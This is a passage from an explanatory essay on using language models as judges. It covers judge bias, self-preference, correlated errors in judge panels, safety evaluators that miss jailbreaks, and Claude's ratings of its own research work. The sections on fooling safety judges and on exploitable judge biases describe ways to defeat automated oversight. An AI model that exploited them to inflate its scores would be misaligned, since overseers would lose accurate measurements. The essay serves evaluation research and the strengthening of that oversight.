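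Human raters sometimes share errors, as when staff have all learned the same outdated returns policy, but adding more people still reduces error more reliably than adding more model judges. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 people and six models score the same 150 items. The average score of each group was highly reliable, but the two averages agreed less well with each other, so averaging over more models would mostly have given a more precise estimate of how models score the items. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that without outside information about the judges' quality, there are limits to what anyone can learn from their scores, and averaging doesn't remove those limits.

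Defenders of judges can reply that a consistent error is easier to correct than a scattered one, because a firm can measure and subtract it, as PPI does. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) proposes a similar correction for win rates. This works if the error is constant, as it may be for two similar versions of the retailer's assistant. But Luna's error varied by company, so a developer would have to measure it separately for each system.

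Measuring the error also takes more labels than testing for parity. If the judge and the staff disagree on 10% of answers, 100 marked answers are enough to estimate the judge's average leniency only to within about six points either way, which is too imprecise to detect a five-point bias. Narrowing that to two points would take nearly 1,000 marked answers, almost the whole test.

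## How often judges err and whether the errors change conclusions

How much checking a judge needs depends partly on how often judges are wrong. The largest recent study, by Norman and colleagues, suggests that error rates vary greatly with the judge and the task. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models on three benchmarks. MT-Bench contains the human votes that Zheng and colleagues gathered. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers on subjects such as maths and coding, and one answer in each pair is objectively better. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

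On JudgeBench, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The best judges agreed with the labels on about 96% of the pairs and the worst on about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. On MT-Bench, kappa ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51. The table shows six of the judges, with each judge's rank among the 21 in brackets.

| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Self-agreement | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
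| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 (1st) | 0.84 (2nd) | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 (2nd) | 0.88 (1st) | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 (5th) | 0.28 (20th) | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 (14th) | 0.58 (12th) | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 (17th) | 0.72 (5th) | 0.888 | 0.020 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 (18th) | 0.29 (19th) | 0.992 | 0.192 |

Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but was one of the worst judges on questions with a right answer, so a developer who chose it for its MT-Bench rank would have had a poor judge for those questions. Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places between benchmarks. Some of this movement is noise, because judges in neighbouring places on MT-Bench differ by less than 0.01 on average, but Llama's drop is far too large to be noise.

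The researchers also switched off or limited built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so some of these judges may do better in normal use.

### Why 85% agreement became a kappa of 0.5

Norman and colleagues emphasise that plain agreement flatters a judge. On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its agreement rate, and they attribute the gap to agreement by chance. With three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie), they put chance agreement at about one third. But a judge with 85% agreement would then have a kappa of

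$$\frac{0.85 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.78$$

and not the 0.5 or so that they report.

Ties appear to explain about half of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement rate of 85% and its kappa of 0.51. The agreement rate leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to an agreement rate of about 67% on all pairs. Counting ties would then account for about 18 points of the 34-point gap, and correcting for chance would account for the other 16. GPT-4's agreement rate fell by a similar amount when Zheng and colleagues counted ties.

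A kappa of 0.5 is also less worrying given how often people disagree with each other. In Zheng and colleagues' study, two people agreed on 63% to 67% of pairs when ties counted, which by the same arithmetic is a kappa of about 0.45 to 0.50. Most of the 21 judges were therefore close to the human level on MT-Bench. Human disagreement limits every judge's score, which probably also explains why the benchmark separates the judges so poorly.

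A developer should check whether an agreement rate includes ties before comparing it with other figures. Ties matter little for deciding which of two clearly different models is better, but they matter more when two versions are nearly equal, because a judge that rarely declares a tie will count many trivial differences as wins.

### Position, length and formatting

Position bias has become small in many judges. For 12 of the 21 judges, the favoured position won less than 55% of the time. Only Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two judges with the highest self-agreement, had a bias above 0.10.

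The order in which a judge sees two answers affects its verdict more when the questions are harder. When Norman and colleagues swapped the answers, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, the harder benchmark. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below 4% on both.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, the test used pairs of identical answers, where the judge can declare a tie. Position probably matters more when the answers differ and the choice is difficult.

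The evidence on length conflicts more sharply. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Soumik padded 50 answers to nearly three times their length without adding facts, then scored bias as the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the padded answer minus the share in which it preferred the original. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers.

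Soumik's test is better for this purpose because it changes the length while holding the facts fixed. Among ordinary answers, length is confounded with quality and with people's tastes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that simple rules based only on an answer's surface form could reproduce 67% of the human votes on MT-Bench, so a judge could rely heavily on form there and still appear to agree with people. Newer judges may have less of this problem, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that stronger judges showed less position and length bias but were not free of either.

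Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. When two answers had the same content but one used headings and bullet points, four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted one, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Two people who reviewed 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is very small, but the gap is large enough to be a concern when comparing a model that uses bullet points often with one that doesn't.

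A judge that ignores all these features can still miss a change that matters. Chen, Chen and colleagues asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. An edit might turn "may improve performance in this basin" into "improves performance in all basins". Three people decided which edits made a claim go further. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that changed only things like formatting or word order, but changed it after only 32% of the edits that should have mattered. For edits that removed a hedge such as "may", the figure was 21%. A lower threshold for objecting would catch more of these edits but also cause more false alarms.

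### A minimum protocol, and what it leaves out

Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before anyone deploys a judge:

1. Report kappa or a similar chance-corrected figure beside plain agreement, and treat it as the main result.
2. Show the judge each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature zero, with stored responses turned off, and report how well it agrees with itself.
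4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one based on correct answers.
5. If its self-agreement is above 0.95, confirm that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

These checks take little effort, and the fourth would have exposed the problem with Llama 3.3 70B. But a firm could complete all five on public benchmarks without anyone reading an answer from its own product. The retailer's judge might do well on maths and coding and still misjudge answers about the returns policy. The second and fifth checks also don't apply to it, because it marks one answer at a time. For a judge like this, the 200 answers marked by staff are more useful than all five checks.

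### Attempts to make judges less biased

Developers often try to fix a judge by changing how they prompt it. Soumik compared nine methods and found that the same method could improve a judge's performance on one benchmark and worsen it on another.

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the answers in both orders, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better but the other looks attractive, it lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 73% to 62%. People often rate MT-Bench pairs as ties, so replacing conflicting verdicts with a tie can correct them. On LLMBar a tie is always wrong, so the method cannot raise agreement.

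Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict was safer. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 58% to 65% on MT-Bench and from 74% to 87% on LLMBar. Adding a scoring rubric and judging each pair of answers in both orders gave the best MT-Bench result, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. But no method gave a statistically significant improvement for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o on MT-Bench. The combined method raised Claude's agreement with people by more than 11 points but also slightly increased its preference for formatted answers, from 0.68 to 0.73, so higher agreement doesn't show that a particular bias has shrunk.

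Dev and colleagues at RAND tested more elaborate ways of scoring single answers, on essays, biology questions, DNA-ordering tasks and responses to harmful requests. They had a model rewrite the rubric, broke it into weighted parts, scored each required item separately, or used software to search for a better prompt. None was consistently better than giving the model the experts' rubric in one prompt.

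That simple method's scores were on average 9 to 25 percentage points closer to the experts' scores than those of the baseline graders. The baseline graders were smaller or older models using the same rubric, so the gain comes mostly from using a better model. The useful result for developers is that more elaborate prompting mostly didn't improve on the simple method.

### Medicine, payments and safety

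General benchmarks give little idea of how well a judge will do in a specialised field. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026), three leading models scored answers to medical cases using the same rubrics as physicians. On three of the five tasks, the best model for the task agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. On the other two, the best model agreed with physicians 87% and 84% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 92% and 95% of the time.

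The judges weren't consistently strict or lenient either. Claude Opus 4.6 gave diagnoses an average score of 71% on one set of published cases, where physicians gave 88%, but its scores on emergency-room cases were four points higher than the physicians'. A hospital that measured Claude's strictness on the first task and adjusted for it on the second would have moved the scores further from the physicians'.

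A judge's accuracy can also vary between criteria within one task. For example, a judge may reliably detect missing facts but miss an unsafe treatment. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five judges with clinicians, in which the best judge matched the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The paper recommends validating judges on each criterion separately.

Model judges of medical responses seem particularly likely to be too lenient when assessing caution. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judges assessed whether models expressed enough uncertainty when a case lacked important details. All four approved more responses than the stricter of two clinicians did, although the comparison covered only 50 responses. But in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), scores from a group of model judges correlated more strongly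 with an expert panel's diagnosis scores (0.68) than a second human panel's scores did (0.40). The second panel scored only 30 cases, so its figure is uncertain, but the result is a reason not to assume that human judges are better.

*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on risk assessment in payments. The models explained why some kinds of merchant are riskier than others, then scored one another's explanations out of ten. Their scores averaged 0.46 points above those of 26 industry experts. If the error were the same for every explanation, it wouldn't affect the ranking, but a firm that accepted anything above 8.0 would pass work the experts rated at 7.6.

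A safety judge can agree with people on most responses and still miss many successful jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by how well they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. Its automated evaluator agreed with people on 89% of 600 responses and wrongly reported a jailbreak in 2.3% of the harmless ones, but it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. These rates imply that about 41% of the responses were successful jailbreaks and that the evaluator would have reported about 33%, so the models would have looked safer than they were.

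Mistaking harmless text for harmful text can also be a common error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked safety judges against 6,442 human-verified responses and found them only slightly better than chance, on average, when the attacks or models changed. Some attacks appeared to succeed because they produced harmless text that the judge labelled harmful. A researcher who kept refining an attack against such a judge could end up with one that mostly fools the judge instead of getting harmful text from the model.

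Graders that aren't language models make mistakes too. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, OpenAI said in February 2026 that many of the benchmark's tests it had audited rejected correct solutions. As with the CORE-Bench grader that rejected the answer 96.12, the code ran as written, and people had to examine the rejected answers to find the fault.

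### How to find out why a judge is wrong

Somebody has to read the judge's mistakes to find out what the developer should fix, because the error rate alone doesn't show it. The retailer can start with the 20 answers in its sample of 200 on which the judge and the staff disagreed. The judge failed 11 that the staff had passed and passed nine that the staff had failed.

To find out who was right, a senior member of staff first marks the 20 disputed answers again, using the returns policy and without knowing which verdict came from the judge. The firm mixes in 20 answers on which the two verdicts agreed, partly so that the reviewer can't guess which ones are in dispute. Reviewing only the disagreements would also miss answers that both sides got wrong, so the judge's agreement rate could only rise or stay the same. *AI Security Leaderboard* had people relabel every disagreement blind, but a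 firm with thousands of disagreements would take a random sample.

Suppose the reviewer leaves the agreed answers unchanged but sides with the judge on three of the disputed ones, finding that two answers the staff had passed were wrong and one they had failed was right. The judge's sensitivity barely changes, at 95%, but its specificity rises from 25% (three of 12 wrong answers caught) to 38% (five of 13). When wrong answers are rare, a few labelling errors by staff can change the measured specificity a lot.

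The reviewer then sorts the 17 remaining errors by cause:

| Cause | Example | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | The marking scheme doesn't say whether an answer must mention postage | 5 | 1 |
| Missing knowledge | The judge has last year's returns policy | 1 | 5 |
| Format | Software cuts off long answers before the judge sees them | 2 | 0 |
| Bias | A friendly, detailed answer gets the fee wrong | 1 | 2 |

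The judge's written explanation may suggest a cause, but the firm should test it by changing one thing and running the judge again. If the judge reverses its verdict when given the current policy, the problem was probably missing knowledge, and if it does so after someone removes the friendly filler, the problem was probably bias. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), a senior physician reviewed 74 disagreements between experts and a judge and identified six recurring patterns, which the judge's kappa of 0.65 with the experts couldn't have revealed.

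Next, the firm splits the errors by topic and by the model that wrote the answer. The safety leaderboard's evaluator missed 33% of jailbreaks about biology but only 11% of those about hacking, so its overall miss rate of 24% is too low for biology and too high for hacking. At the retailer, perhaps six of the eight wrongly passed answers concern returns. Eight errors are too few to be confident of a pattern, so staff should mark about 50 more passed answers on that topic. They should also mark some answers from the assistant's previous version. If the judge passes a larger share of the new version's bad answers, its scores will exaggerate any improvement.

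Most of the repairs are then simple. The firm gives the judge the current policy, adds a rule about postage to the marking scheme and stops the software from cutting off answers. It could also use a rule-based check instead of the judge for the return period.

The repaired judge needs a retest on fresh answers, for the same reason the original validation needed them. Staff could plant errors in some of these answers, including kinds that didn't appear in the first sample. The firm should also run the judge on a new random sample, because a judge that now rejects every answer would catch every planted error.

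### When a different judge gives a different conclusion

A judge's errors matter most when they change what somebody concludes. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten reasoning models on 600 question-answer pairs. Changing the prompt or the model rarely affected the judge's accuracy much, but a more detailed prompt shifted its leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and a different model shifted it by as much as 56.1 points.

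Two equally accurate judges can therefore produce very different scores. Suppose half of 100 answers are correct and each judge makes 20 mistakes. If one judge's only mistakes are passing wrong answers and the other's are failing correct ones, their pass rates will be 70% and 30%. The result of any release rule based on a fixed percentage, like the retailer's 90%, depends on which judge the firm uses.

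Rankings also change, though less often. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had four judges rank models on two benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, replacing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge with one of Anthropic's Sonnet models reversed the order of about 18% to 29% of model pairs, though some of these reversals may be due to answers that were cut short. On AlpacaEval, switching judges reversed only about 2% to 7% of pairs.

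Developers without human labels often check a ranking by repeating it with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairs of chatbots for which human voters had a clear favourite. GPT-6 Luna's judgements gave a statistically significant conclusion for 14 pairs, but only seven of these matched the human favourite. When Han and Kim kept only the conclusions that Claude Haiku 4.5's judgements also supported, seven of the remaining eight were right, but 15 pairs had no conclusion.

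Pairing Haiku with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did not improve accuracy, because both were right on the same 22 pairs and wrong on the remaining one. A majority vote of all five judges was right on only 20. Without human votes, a developer couldn't have known whether adding the second judge removed errors or just duplicated the first one's verdicts.

Other findings have held up when the judge was changed. *Omni-Persona* (2026), which tests how well models adapt to individual users, swapped a small judge for a stronger one and found that the scores changed more than the main ranking did. Buckley and colleagues replaced the physician graders in five published studies with a small model they had trained on physicians' scores. It reproduced the main findings of all five, including that GPT-4 did at least as well as physicians on some diagnostic and management tasks. This is good evidence for a judge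 trained on labels from the task at hand, but weak evidence about one without that training, since the leading models in the same paper often disagreed with physicians and with each other.

Researchers can sometimes work out that a judge's errors are unlikely to reverse a finding. For example, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to compare how often models gave harmful responses after different kinds of safety training. People agreed with the judge on 186 of 200 responses, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements the judge had labelled a harmful response safe. If it misses the same share of harmful responses from every model, the safest model will still rank as the safest, and the true differences will be larger than the reported ones.

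The harmful-response rates themselves are less reliable. They may be much too low, although the paper calls them mild underestimates. The researchers picked 100 responses that the judge had labelled harmful and 100 that it had labelled safe, and 13 of the "safe" ones were harmful. If those 100 were typical, a model with a reported rate of 10% would have a true rate of about 22%.

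## Whether a judge shares the errors of the model it grades

A judge with high average accuracy can still rank two models in the wrong order if its mistakes help one of them more than the other. Suppose model A is right on 70% of questions and model B on 75%. The judge accepts 90% of each model's correct answers (its sensitivity), but it rejects only 50% of A's wrong answers, compared with 70% of B's (its specificity), perhaps because A tends to make mistakes that the judge would make too. The judge would then mark 78% of A's answers and 75% of B's as correct, and so rank A above B.

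| | True accuracy | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 70% | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | 78% |
| **Model B** | 75% | 0.9 × 75 = 67.5 | 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 | 75% |

The judge puts A, the worse model, ahead by three points, even though its verdicts are right for 78% of A's answers and 85% of B's. A cruder judge might pass 70% of correct answers and fail 60% of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. It would be right only about 67% of the time, but it would score A at 61% and B at 62.5%, which is the right order. For choosing between models, keeping a judge's errors independent of which model wrote the answer matters more than keeping them rare.

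In this example, A overtakes B once the judge's specificity on A's answers falls below 60%, so a ten-point difference in specificity would cancel B's lead. A firm that validated the judge on an equal mix of both models' answers would measure about 82% agreement and have no reason to doubt the ranking.

### Self-preference

Self-preference, in which a model rates its own answers higher than they deserve, is the best-known way a judge's errors can depend on who wrote the answer. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models compare news summaries and found that self-preference correlated with a model's ability to recognise its own writing.

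A model that usually prefers its own answers may be right to do so. If it writes the better answer 80% of the time, a perfect judge would choose its answer 80% of the time. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a "gold judgment" of each answer's quality from the score the judge gives its own answer. The gold judgments came from a majority vote of three other models, so this control can't detect errors that those models share with the judge. Maths and coding questions avoid this problem because researchers can check the answers directly.

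Another approach is to have different judges score the same answer. Wang and colleagues compared each model's score for its own explanation of merchant risk with the average score from the other judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored their own work 0.77 and 0.71 points higher, out of ten, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored theirs about 0.3 points lower. Hiding the models' names shrank these differences by about a quarter but didn't reverse them. Since GPT-5.1 and Claude were also the closest to human experts, they may just be stricter with everyone's work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, removes the effect of strictness by comparing ranks. If other judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the bias is two places, however harshly that model scores.

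A judge might also vote for its own wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions on which the judge's own answer had been worse than a reference answer, and replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. They counted as self-preference only how much more often the judge voted for its own answer than for the replacement. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time, which leaves a self-preference of 19 points.

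Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to reruns of four earlier studies, with a total of 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained, and none remained in the rerun of the 2024 summary experiments. There, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose their own inferior summaries about half the time, but chose other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. Those tests used only 59 to 173 summaries each, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior.

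The other 90% can still reverse a ranking. A judge that can't answer a question is likely to accept wrong answers to it from any model. If model A's mistakes fall mostly on questions the judge can't answer and model B's fall on questions it can, A will get the higher score even if the judge doesn't favour its writing.

Some favouritism extends to other models in the judge's own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare answers from every pair of families, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge graded its own answers. The table gives the share of comparisons that each family won, counting a tie as half a win.

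| Family | Won with its own family's judge | Won with the other three judges | Difference | Its judge's support for it, minus support for other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62% | 54% | 8 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54% | 51% | 3 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54% | 46% | 8 | 6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 50% | 42% | 8 | 0 |

With the answers held fixed, every family did better with its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The last column makes Qwen's judge look heavily biased and Yi's look fair because it also reflects answer quality, and Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

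Awuni and colleagues found that controlling for human verdicts didn't reduce the effect, but their two human raters agreed on only two-thirds of the items. Familiar wording may explain much of the effect. Each word of text from a judge's own family was roughly twice as predictable to the judge as words in other text, and controlling for this reduced the effect by 61%. That portion may not all be bias, since predictable text may sometimes be better.

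These numbers come from older open models that changed their verdict on 55% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, so I would not expect the same numbers from current judges. The five newer judges that Soumik tested didn't consistently favor their own family when choosing between Gemini's and Claude's answers.

### Preference leakage

A judge can also resemble a model that it helped to train. Developers often have a strong model write example answers and train another model to imitate them. If the strong model later judges the trained model, it grades answers that imitate its own. Li, Sun and colleagues named this problem in their 2026 paper *Preference Leakage*. Awuni and colleagues distinguish preference leakage from the family preference they measured, because leakage comes from an overlap between the judge and the source of the training data.

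Leakage could affect the retailer even though it only compares versions of its own assistant. Ordinary self-preference would mostly cancel out between two versions built on the same model. But suppose the firm trained the old version on replies by its staff and the new one on replies by the language model that also runs the judge. The new version may copy that model's phrasing and its misreadings of the returns policy, which the judge will tend to accept. Labels from the same model could have a similar effect. Excluding the judge's own model from the comparison wouldn't help, because it was never one of the versions being compared.

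### Similar models make similar mistakes

Two models can make the same mistakes even if neither trained the other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) gave 39 models 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and how far its choices overlapped with those of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers without an answer key.

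Goel and colleagues measured similarity with an adapted version of Cohen's kappa. It compares how often two models choose the same option with how often two independent models with the same accuracies would. A score of zero means the models agree only as often as independent models would. The score rises when both models choose the same wrong option and falls when they choose different wrong options.

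Each of the nine judges Goel and colleagues tested gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. Accuracy explains part of this, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. This doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Proving that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

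They also found a reversed ranking between real models. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, scored Qwen2.5-7B at 71% and Llama 3.1 70B at 67%, but on the multiple-choice version Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. If those accuracies also held for the free-text answers and the judge passed every correct one, the judge's specificity was about 49% on Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67% on Llama's, close to the figures in the example of models A and B. However, the judge and Qwen2.5-7B come from the same family, so family preference may have contributed.

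### Using a judge from another developer

The usual remedy is to choose a judge from a company that built neither model. This removes direct self-preference and should remove most of the family effect, so it is well worth doing when a developer compares its own model with a rival's. Awuni and colleagues' average effect of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a recent AlpacaEval top ten, although the two scales aren't strictly comparable.

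Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine judges from seven model families. The average correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Goel and colleagues had earlier compared 130 models and found that errors became more alike across developers as accuracy rose. If that trend continues, choosing a judge from a different developer will help less as models improve.

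An outside judge may also favour a third company's systems, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's in Han and Kim's test. The retailer should therefore choose a judge by measuring the errors each candidate makes on each model's answers, and treat the developer's name as a weak guide.

### Panels of judges

Another remedy is to take a majority vote of several judges. Suppose each of three judges is wrong on 20% of answers and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two judges are wrong or if all three are:

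$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104$$

Voting has almost halved the error rate, to 10.4%. With nine such judges, it would fall to about 2%.

Now suppose that 15% of the answers fool all three judges, and each judge makes its remaining mistakes independently. Each judge is still wrong 20% of the time, but the majority is wrong on 15.8% of answers. Adding more judges that are fooled by the same answers could not bring that below 15%. If all three judges make exactly the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, so the firm gains no accuracy by paying for the second and third judges.

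Kohli's panel shows how much independence real judges have. The nine models decided whether one sentence followed from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{eff} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

The panel of nine judges was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates. All nine were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

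Many of the items were ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that a narrow majority of people rejected. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, apart from one unstable method.

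The best single judge was about as accurate as the panel on one dataset and 2.5 to 6.5 points more accurate on the other three. A panel can be less accurate than its best judge even when the judges' errors are independent. If two judges are each wrong 30% of the time and a third is wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong 13.2% of the time.

A panel makes more sense for a firm that doesn't know which judge is best. According to Kohli, a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues found that panels of smaller models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. A panel also dilutes a bias that only one member has, but its membership has to be balanced. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes differed between a panel that represented all four model families equally and a panel with one judge from the same family as one of the competitors.

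Disagreement within a panel also helps find answers that people should read. Kohli's panel was right on 63% of the items its judges disagreed on and 91% of those they agreed on. The firm should still have people check some of the unanimous verdicts, since those contain the mistakes that every judge makes.

### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, but Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so the judge was closely related to the model it assessed. News coverage of the figure soon followed, including Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

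Rating errors could make the figure too high or too low. A Claude model might give Claude too much credit, but Wang and colleagues found that an earlier Claude scored its own work lower than other judges did. The February figure is somewhat reassuring, because it would have been about 10% if the raters had wrongly credited Claude with 10% of the work that people led. But by August, people were probably sharing many more tasks with Claude, which makes it harder to tell who led.

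Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor measurements such as this one. In November, the outside nonprofit METR examined the related question of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR used about 11 weeks of company data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI was much of the reason.

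That supports the view that Claude is doing more of the work, but a rate of improvement can't show whether Claude led 26% of that work or how often Claude's ratings match a person's. Readers also can't examine most of METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

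Outside reviewers could check this directly with fairly little effort by deciding who led each task in a random sample of 200, without seeing Claude's ratings. If they also arrived at 26%, the margin of error would be about six points either way. Comparing their decisions with Claude's would show whether Claude's ratings overstate or understate its own role.

### Validating the judge and the model together

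A firm could validate the judge and each main model separately and still miss that the judge has ranked two models in the wrong order, because the error comes from how the judge grades one model's mistakes. The Federal Reserve advises banks to assess the combined risk of models that share data or methods, as well as each model's own risk, and this advice also suits a judge and the model it grades.

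Measuring the judge's specificity separately for each model takes many labels. An 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between A and B would require about 93 wrong answers from each model. To find that many, staff would have to mark roughly 310 of A's answers and 370 of B's. The retailer's assistant is wrong only 6% of the time, so the retailer's staff would have to mark about 1,550 answers from each version.

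Planted errors are a poor substitute for the assistant's real errors, because the judge may catch them easily but miss the mistakes it shares with the assistant. Customer complaints are a better source of extra cases.

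## Whether human labels are a sound reference

All four positions rely on people's marks at some point. This makes sense when the question is whether an answer states the right return period, since any staff member with the policy open would give the same mark. It makes less sense when competent people would give different marks, are still working out what they want, or can't tell whether the answer is right.

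### Answers that allow two verdicts

Suppose a customer asks about returning opened headphones, and the assistant says they have 30 days but doesn't mention that they must pay the postage. If the marking scheme doesn't cover postage, a careful rater could reasonably pass or fail this answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Evaluators usually make each rater pick one verdict and combine the verdicts into a single "correct" label, which hides that the answer was borderline.

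This can lead a firm to choose the worse of two judges. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are clearly good, 20 are clearly bad and 20 are borderline. If staff have to pass or fail each answer, they fail the borderline ones to be safe.

| | 60 clearly good | 20 clearly bad | 20 borderline | Agreement with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | Pass all | Fail all | Fail all | |
| **Judge A** | Passes all | Fails all | Passes all | 80% |
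| **Judge B** | Passes all | Passes 10, fails 10 | Fails all | 90% |

Staff would accept all of Judge A's verdicts as reasonable, but the firm would choose Judge B, which passes half of the clearly bad answers.

Guerdan and colleagues instead ask raters to select every verdict they consider reasonable, which they call a response set. The judge does the same, several times per answer. Suppose 90% of people accept "pass" for an answer and 40% accept "fail", while the judge includes "pass" in 80% of its runs and "fail" in 70%. The distance between the judge and the raters is the sum of the squared differences, 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. The best judge has the smallest average distance across answers.

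A firm can't work out raters' response sets (all the labels each rater considers reasonable) from forced choices alone. Suppose 35% of raters call a comment toxic when they must pick one label. If 30% of the others would also accept "toxic" as reasonable, then 54.5% of all raters accept it (0.35 + 0.3 × 0.65). A majority vote would keep the comment, but a rule that removes anything at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic would remove it.

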